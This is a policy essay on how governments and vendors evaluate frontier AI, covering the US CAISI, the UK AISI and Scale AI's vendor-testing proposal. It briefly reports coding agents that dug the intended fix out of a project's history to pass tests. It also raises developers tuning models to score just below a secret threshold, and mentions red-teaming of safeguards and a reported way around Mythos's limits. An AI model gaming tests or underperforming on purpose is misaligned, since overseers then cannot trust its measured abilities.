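CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the work. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI ran it on its own servers and tested it on mathematics, science, programming and hacking. It then combined the scores on a single scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points ahead solves about 91%. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with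 GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Z.ai had placed the model's programming ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and that had not leaked into any model's training data. This discrepancy is a good reason to have a public evaluator that writes its own tests and keeps some of them secret.

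For these comparisons, CAISI had better access than an ordinary user, but its access was still limited. To measure what the American models could do, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer filters that block dangerous requests. It did not test versions without trained refusals, like the version OpenAI gave SecureBio.

### A director and a web page

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Mitchell reported on April 23 that the department had instead picked Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

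*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models without restrictions, and in February the department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". It is reasonable to object to a recent Anthropic employee running the tests of Anthropic's models, but Burns could have stepped aside from those tests. A political quarrel with one developer is a bad reason for choosing who tests every developer's models.

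On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan. The new agreements allowed testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

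The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link led to an error message on May 11 and later redirected to CAISI's site. The department gave no explanation. There is no sign that it canceled the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that testing continued. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise if the government takes down the description of it.

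### The order of June 2

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Part of the motive was Anthropic's Mythos, a model good enough at finding flaws in software to be useful both to the people who repair them and to the people who exploit them. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explain how the process works:

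1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of hacking ability.
2. They set a secret threshold. A model above it counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes the final decision.
3. The developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before the public gets the model.

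An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the third step, but Trump feared that it would stifle innovation.

The order gives Commerce only a consultative role, although CAISI had been doing this kind of testing for years. The agencies in charge weren't obviously better prepared. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the necessary expertise. The NSA does have expertise, at least in hacking.

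Compared with CAISI's own agreements, the order moves several powers to the security agencies:

| | CAISI's agreements | The June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | CAISI designs or picks the tests; no agreed limit on how much danger is too much | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in secret |
| Who tests? | CAISI | The government, with CAISI in a supporting role |
| Who chooses the tester? | The government, if the developer agrees to take part | The government, if the developer agrees to take part |
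| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Who sees the results? | The developer, officials and, when CAISI publishes, everyone | Officials, plus any developers and researchers the NSA's director approves |
| Who can act on them? | The developer, or Commerce through export controls | The same |

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding a check by federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from AI developers. That would help with honest errors, but less so if officials wanted to hide something, because the centers depend on the Defense Department for their contracts.

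### The publication halt

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The officials worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

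CAISI already knew how to write a public report without revealing too much. Its GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores and describes the tests without printing the secret questions or any working attack. Officials could have asked for more reports like it and withheld only the dangerous details.

They did let CAISI release its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, so the halt was not total (CAISI, 2026). The reason may be innocent, since the model was already public and the assessment revealed no American company's secrets. But CAISI also found that the model lagged behind the best American ones. If the government publishes assessments of foreign models and withholds those of American models, the public will get too favorable a view of the American ones, even if every published number is correct.

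Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His letter, Budd (2026), relies heavily on CAISI's reports about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it credits with helping American businesses avoid unsafe products. It cites the Journal as its source for the halt. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The pause was supposed to last while officials carried out the order. They finished the testing framework in August, but in November ABC News still described the office as having stopped publishing its research.

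### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it of a way around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The government's new testing process did not exist yet.

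CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between people close to the president. They included David Sacks, the former AI czar, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played little part when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

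Outsiders can't really know which argument won in a private meeting, and CAISI's results may have mattered more than its allies think. Either way, nobody had to take them into account. Transformer also notes that developers' published descriptions of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers decide what to include and some of CAISI's work is classified.

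### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework for testing models under the order. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests cover hacking ability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start using it. Five weeks later the document was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

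On September 9, a coalition of 28 groups, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, sent a letter asking the president to publish the framework (ARI 2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing it only with the largest developers would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture. They also thought Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules.

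The groups are right about most of the document. Developers who knew the test questions or the exact threshold could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that risk doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it.

It is also unclear whether the framework is voluntary in practice, as Hess (2026) pointed out in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, before the framework was complete. Formally, a developer can refuse to take part, or release its model after 30 days even if the government objects. But the Brennan Center expects developers to fear legal and financial retaliation if they do, and the directive against Anthropic made that fear more reasonable. Developers may therefore bear the burdens of a legal requirement without the usual protections. Carvao wants Congress to provide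 those protections by defining which models and risks the reviews cover, setting deadlines and requiring suitably general public reports.

### The money and the fight over where CAISI belongs

CAISI has roughly $15 million this year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

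Transformer describes two attempts in Congress to strengthen the office. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into law and authorize $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted to authorize more when the House Science Committee worked on the bill in late June. But House rules barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, so they never formally introduced their amendments. Authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law.

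The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million. That is up to $500,000 for each of the 200 or more auditors that Stein and colleagues had in mind. With $20 million, there would be at most $100,000 for each, too little for competitive salaries and computing. But the draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, and by July it had almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

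Both proposals also address where in government the office should sit. The Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors. The other bill calls for a study of whether to move it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which a safety finding can hinder. The Energy Department looks like the best fit of the three, since it has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving the office there could reduce the conflict between safety and growth, but it would still answer to the president.

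### Closer to the White House

The administration has been moving some of the office's staff without moving the office itself. In October it planned to have three senior CAISI officials work at the White House under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the office. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

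The November 3 elections brought no immediate change. On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Fall had resigned after a few months, and NIST's head was also serving as CAISI's acting director. Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published a chemistry test in October under an agreement with CAISI.

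Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the office would gain prominence and perhaps money. The second view deserves some weight, because CAISI's distance from the White House didn't help it in June. AISI is also close to its government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. Access to political leaders can make an evaluator more useful, as long as those leaders can't also decide which of its findings the public sees.

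### Can a law make a public evaluator independent?

The publication halt is much better evidence of political control than of regulatory capture. A few officials could stop the office from publishing without changing a law, holding a hearing or giving a public reason, and they could have done the same to protect a favored company or punish an unpopular one. The halt is poor evidence of capture because its reported purpose was security, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

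A private evaluator may be no freer to publish, since OpenAI usually requires its outside assessors to get its approval for what they release. But a developer and a government usually have different things to hide. Having both a public institute and a private evaluator test the same model is therefore safer than relying on either one alone, as long as the same people can't stop both from publishing.

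The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have made independent public oversight harder. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the White House. The Federation expects the rulings to significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. It wants Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers.

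Neither decision explains what happened to CAISI, because the office writes no binding rules for courts to interpret and its director never had legal protection against being fired. The rulings matter more for designing a replacement. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't rely on making an AI commission independent by restricting the president's power to fire its members.

A statute could still protect CAISI's work, though not its director. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's duties into law would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority. The Weather Service's legal duty to forecast gives it some protection. A similar law could require CAISI to test certain models, publish its results by a deadline and tell Congress whenever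 somebody blocks a report.

The biggest loophole in a duty to publish would be classification. Classified results would almost certainly be exempt, and the June order already classifies the main hacking tests. Congress could require an unclassified summary of every assessment and have the full version sent to its own committees. The AI Security and Innovation Act, as Transformer describes it, would mainly let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and a little more money. That would help it recruit good people, but a law that did only that would let officials keep their findings secret.

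## The UK AI Security Institute and the private assurance market

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more money than CAISI and more influence on its own government, but it has no more legal power over developers. The British government is also trying to build a private market in AI assurance, so Britain is a good place to see whether free public testing drives private testers out or makes their work easier.

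### Money, staff and influence

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the government will spend £240 million on AISI over the four years to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and, according to Transformer, more than three times its staff, so it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee.

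Some of that difference can pay for computing. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests may underestimate how well a model can hack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails a hacking task on a small budget may succeed with more attempts or more time.

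AISI pays less than the private sector, yet *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts recruiting top technical staff among the institute's main successes. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ and wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that he was struck by how many of his new colleagues had direct experience of frontier AI. Early access to unreleased models is probably part of the attraction, since few employers apart from the developers can offer it.

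AISI's leaders also have the prime minister's attention. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September 2026 and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). At the end of November, AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He quoted them to a parliamentary committee on November 30, when he warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

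CAISI had no such audience when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. But AISI is a directorate that answers to ministers, and a British government that disliked its findings could stop it from publishing them, much as American officials stopped CAISI. There is no sign that any British government has tried.

### How AISI tests an unreleased model

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The time is usually short, so staff write and approve the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model, according to AISI's *Early lessons*. This also makes it harder to change the method afterward to get a tidier result. Staff use code names for each company and each exercise.

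AISI asks for the kind of access that OpenAI gave SecureBio, which included the model with its outer filters off and a second version without trained refusals. It also wants to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a particular kind of task. A criminal who stole the model could do all of this, so a test without this access may miss what the model can do. AISI also asks developers not to log its questions, so that they stay out of training data.

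The developer receives the results before release. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI described how AISI had attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, as well as models that had not been trained to refuse requests. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI made fixes as the reports came in, and AISI then attacked the improved version.

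By November 2026 AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In their reports, the developers credit AISI with several finds and CAISI with none, but the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, which is one more reason to treat those credits with caution.

The public sees much less of AISI's findings than developers do. AISI publishes individual studies and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results from many models. In the first edition, AISI found that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

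The AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking ability of open-weight models and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. It found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI had placed GLM-5.2 six months behind on a broader set of tests, so the two governments got similar results using their own methods.

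Even if AISI helps OpenAI build safeguards against a dangerous hacking skill, people may be able to download a model with a similar skill within about half a year. Z.ai and DeepSeek can improve their next models, but they can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Seventeen days without early access

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. A US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The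 White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

That is a reasonable aim, but AISI had no legal means to object. The block lasted until October 11, when the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind (The Straits Times (2026), *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster (2026), *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The three September models had by then been public for almost three weeks, so it was too late for AISI to help fix anything before their release.

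AISI chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions, but developers decide which unreleased models it sees. A developer that dislikes a finding can delay sharing its next model or share a less useful version. I know of no case in which AISI softened a result for this reason, and its letter to Burnham was not good publicity for the industry. But AISI sends its most sensitive findings to developers in private, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had softened them.

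AISI doesn't need a developer's permission to download open-weight models or to use released models as any customer would. But developers control access to models before release and any deeper access than customers get, and AISI needs both to find a dangerous ability before the public gets it.

Parliament could make that access a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a law would work against a reluctant developer, but less well if the White House objected, because an American company might then have to defy one government or the other. The changes ministers proposed in October concern the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and would not give AISI a right to test models.

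### Too early to certify a model

AISI refused in its first year to certify models as safe, and it doesn't seem to have changed its position. Its directors wrote in their November letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

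The letter is about making AI safe, which is slightly different from testing it, but an evaluator who can't tell whether a safeguard will hold can't honestly certify the model that depends on it. AISI's warning about tests that use little compute supports the same conclusion, since a model that passes with one amount of compute might fail with more.

### Certifying the assessors instead

The government's plan for the private market avoids this problem by vouching for the assessors. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance considered three options: certifying individual professionals, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favored starting with the professionals because the technical standards needed for the other two options were still immature. The first steps were a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor should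 have.

The roadmap also created an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new assurance technologies. The fund is less than a fifth of AISI's average annual budget, yet the industry it supports already employs 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Most of these employees don't test frontier models, because assurance also covers work such as checking a recruitment tool for bias.

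Shortly before the roadmap came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American one, interviewed 15 professionals and experts about turning assurance into a profession. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) report in *Going pro?* that the interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor should know the technology, the law and how to manage risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should award qualifications. Some thought technical standards would make the work more consistent, while others found that standards narrowed what an assessor looked at. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is no "silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks for different specialties, which makes sense because someone who can audit a bank's lending software may know nothing about pathogens.

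Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are, but they show how much the profession still has to settle. A qualification also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *Going pro?* defines a third-party assessor as one that has no contract with the company it assesses, and calls an assessor with such a contract a second party. Under these definitions, much of what vendors sell as third-party assurance would be second-party. Groves and colleagues also advise the industry to explain how assurance helps clients win customers and revenue. This is good advice for selling assurance, but a client who buys it to increase revenue won't welcome a bad result.

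The six questions have different answers for AISI and for the private market:

| | AISI | Private assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | AISI designs the tests; no agreed limit on danger | The client and the assessor, with help from voluntary standards |
| Who tests? | AISI | A vendor |
| Who chooses the tester? | The government, if the developer agrees to take part | The client |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The client |
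| Who sees the results? | The developer and officials; the public sees a selection | Usually the client |
| Who can act on them? | The developer | The client |

### What AISI gives away

AISI helps vendors most through Inspect, its free testing software. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. A new firm that adopts Inspect doesn't have to write its own system for asking a model thousands of questions and grading the answers, and it can hire people who already know the software. AISI has also released an Engineering Playbook, which it presented to other institutes in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

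The Seoul meeting coincided with the first joint guidance from a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* takes new evaluators through an automated test in order:

1. Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Survey existing tests and reject any that are too easy to separate the best models, or whose answers the models may have seen in training.
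3. Fix the prompts, the scoring rules and the budget, and use the same scoring for every model.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires, and record each change.
5. Run the test, keep track of the results and look for errors.

The network also recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a sample of answers. A small firm could follow most of this free guidance, but it leaves out the harder parts of a vendor's job, which are building new tests, interpreting the results, and doing red-teaming, uplift studies or tests of AI agents.

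Much less is public about what AISI buys from vendors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help the government become a bigger customer. AISI would set requirements for British firms that test models used in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. They admit this would take AISI beyond its role as a security research body. It would also occupy staff who could be testing frontier models.

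### Does free testing crowd vendors out?

AISI tests frontier models at no charge. It also competes with vendors by giving away software that a company might otherwise sell and by hiring from the same small group of experts.

Even so, developers also use other evaluators when AISI tests their models, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research for GPT-5.6. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park with attracting a cluster of assurance firms and think tanks to Britain. This suggests that AISI helped the industry grow, but the industry might have grown anyway as more businesses adopted AI. Nobody knows how much more developers would have spent on vendors if AISI had not existed, and the 17 days in the fall were too short to find out.

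AISI does little to crowd out private vendors outside frontier testing, because it doesn't check products such as a hospital's chatbot or a bank's lending software. A lack of customers is a bigger threat to those vendors. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed expected regulation and market demand to drive the profession's growth, but governments were loosening regulation at the time.

Free software such as Inspect meets only a small part of a vendor's needs for the hardest tests. A serious hacking test can use a lot of computing power, and the vendor needs the developer's permission to run it on an unreleased model.

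## Scale AI's proposal that vendors test and government interprets

Scale AI, an American vendor, wants the US government to rely less on developers' accounts of their own models and have companies like Scale test them. Officials would decide what to test for and what the results mean. Meta, which develops frontier models, owns 49% of Scale, so the plan depends on whether government supervision can make up for a vendor's conflict of interest.

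### The plan of May 2026

Scale set out the plan on May 20 in Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). Anthropic had recently given a small group of organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Scale objected that private companies were deciding who got time to prepare. Its alternative has four steps:

1. Government agencies name the risks that worry them, such as an attack on a power grid, and supply experts on those risks.
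2. Developers provide early access to their models under formal agreements.
3. Vendors, which Scale calls the "backbone" of the system, build the tests, run them and report to the government.
4. Agencies interpret the findings and warn other agencies, industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. Developers also get findings they can act on.

Scale says this would put the government "at both ends" and could start immediately, without a new law or agency. The plan is milder than the 2005 weather bill because it would not ban any public testing.

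The proposal is weaker, though, because it does not rely on a law. Scale complains that developers control what outsiders test and what the public learns, and wants a systematic approach "that should be required". But under voluntary agreements a developer can still refuse access or set the terms. For example, Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, reported in June that Meta, a part-owner of Scale, was the only major US developer without a formal agreement to share its models with CAISI.

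### What the 2025 agreement produced

As evidence that its plan works, Scale cites an agreement it made in February 2025 with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The agreement made Scale the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale and the institute would develop tests together in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and programming. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models.

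The agreement is a poor model for the plan. It let developers choose whether to share their results with the institute, so a company could withhold bad ones. It also covered general abilities, and Scale now argues that general benchmarks can't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The government's role has shrunk too. Scale AI wrote in its 2025 announcement that the government would create benchmarks and independent companies would run them, but in the 2026 account, Scale also builds the benchmarks.

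| | The 2025 agreement | The 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | CAISI and Scale | Agencies name the risks; vendors design the tests |
| Who tests? | Scale | Vendors |
| Who chooses the tester? | The developer, by deciding to use Scale | Probably the government; Scale doesn't specify |
| Who pays? | Not stated | Probably the government, which would "commission" tests |
| Who sees the results? | The developer, and CAISI if the developer agrees | The government and the developer; others if officials tell them |
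| Who can act on them? | The developer | The developer, or the government under existing laws |

Published results came slowly. *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), a podcast from that June, covered Scale's work with the American and British institutes. Knight, who had left the US institute for Scale, described the work only as "preliminary research". Scale Labs' *Papers*, a list of the company's research up to February 2026, lists no author as employed by CAISI or NIST. The closest paper in subject is FORTRESS, a Knight-led test of national security and public safety risks.

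The chemistry test that FedScoop reported in October 2026 was the partnership's first published benchmark. It appeared 20 months after the agreement and five months after Scale cited the partnership as a success. Outsiders can judge the partnership only by this benchmark, though Scale may have done useful private work before it appeared, and secrecy can make a test better.

### Meta's stake and the customers who left

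Scale mainly sells training data, which it gets by paying people to label and grade material for AI models. It also sells evaluations, and has named OpenAI and the Pentagon's AI office as customers for them. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in the company. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the 49% stake has no voting rights and values Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to work on its most advanced AI but kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale. Meta is also a large customer, and Semafor describes the investment as partly advance payment for data.

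Meta's rivals worried that Scale's data work would reveal their plans. OpenAI's finance chief first said that OpenAI would keep using Scale, but days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing Scale out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said the phase-out had begun before Meta's deal with Scale because OpenAI needed more specialized data. Google reportedly planned to leave, and Verdict reported that Microsoft and xAI were considering it. The departures may not have been complete or permanent, since *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the developers that Scale's data team serves.

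Scale says it remains independent. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, said that Meta had "no preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

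Those promises limit leaks, and Meta's lack of votes limits its direct control, but Scale still has a financial reason to keep Meta happy. Even if Scale's results were honest, a report that a Google model was dangerous could lead Google to suspect Scale of helping Meta, and a mild report on a Meta model would look just as suspicious.

### Does the government lack the capacity, and do vendors have it?

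CAISI had already completed dozens of evaluations when Scale claimed that Washington has no standing, independent ability to evaluate frontier models, so the claim was wrong. A fairer complaint is that CAISI is small, but Congress could give CAISI the money it would pay vendors. Knight made part of the case for doing so on the podcast, arguing that many independent researchers lack the computing power for thorough safety work and that the government can afford it.

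Scale has a better point about speed. It wants the government to be able to assess a new Chinese model within days, but CAISI didn't publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, which was released in June, until mid-July.

Vendors do have relevant skills. Scale helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Knight mentioned a team of 50 red-teaming experts in Dallas. But a vendor's capacity can also disappear. Summer Yue, the research director who praised the 2025 agreement as a landmark, had left by that November, according to Scale Labs' list. Scale also concedes that agencies have expertise "that no outside evaluator can replicate". If so, government experts need to help write the tests, a task Scale assigns to vendors.

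### Impartial at both ends, but not in the middle

The claim that government control at both ends would keep the work impartial is the weakest part of the argument. Officials might choose the risk and read the report, but the vendor would still choose the tasks, the prompts, the scoring and how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 87%. A vendor that wanted to please a developer could allow one attempt, accurately report the likely failure and leave the agency with the false impression that the model can't do the task.

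Honest vendors can make mistakes that a score doesn't reveal. NIST describes coding agents that looked through a project's stored history and found the fix they were supposed to work out themselves. Agents with internet access can also find published answers, as Scale itself reported. An official who sees only the final score would think the model was better at programming than it was, so somebody has to read the record of what the model did.

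An agency that no longer builds or runs tests can still compare reports from two vendors and check whether a report covers the risk the agency asked about. To catch the problems above, it would need to see the full test records and rerun a sample of the tasks. It could also have the vendor test a model whose abilities CAISI had already measured. These further checks require computing power, access to models and people who have run tests, and an agency that only reads reports will probably lose those people.

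Officials can have ties to a vendor too. Senior CAISI staff were to work under two White House officials, one of whom, Michael Kratsios, was a Scale executive for the four years between Trump's terms, according to Fortune (2025). That makes government supervision less reassuring, though it doesn't show that he favors the company.

### The procurement rules on conflicts of interest

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* already requires officials to identify contractors' significant conflicts of interest and avoid, neutralize or mitigate them before awarding a contract, although an agency head can waive the rules. The Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a proposed update, defines the three types of conflict that lawyers distinguish.

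**Unequal access to information** arises when the government gives one bidder useful information that its rivals lack. If CAISI hired a vendor to check a competitor's tests and showed it the competitor's methods and prices, the vendor could use them to win the next contract. Officials can give all bidders the same information or require a firewall that keeps the information from the people preparing the bid.

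Developers have more to fear from a vendor that learns about their unreleased models. The existing rules address this with the example of a company that studies other firms' laser research for the government. The company must sign agreements to protect those firms' secrets and may not use them to sell its own lasers. By the same logic, Scale would not be allowed to use what it learned from testing a Google model to improve the data it sells to Meta. This would be hard to enforce because testers remember what they have seen.

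**Biased ground rules** arise when a contractor shapes the requirements for a contract that it could later win. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI, according to NIST. Mohamed's *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* describes how Scale also helps governments put AI systems into use. If Scale wrote the test for choosing such a system and then offered its own, it could design the test to favor what its system did well. The usual remedy is to keep the contractor out of the later competition. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that defines how a rocket fuel must perform can't win the contract to produce it.

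A contractor has **impaired objectivity** when its other interests give it a reason to be less than impartial. Scale would have this conflict when testing for CAISI if the model came from Meta, one of Meta's rivals, or a developer that buys Scale's data.

The existing rules fit this case badly. They restrict hiring a company to evaluate its own or a competitor's offers to the government, but a developer that submits a model for a safety test isn't offering to sell anything. The closest example is a contractor that can't advise license applicants while it helps an agency process their applications. CAISI doesn't issue licenses, so officials would have to apply the general principle by analogy.

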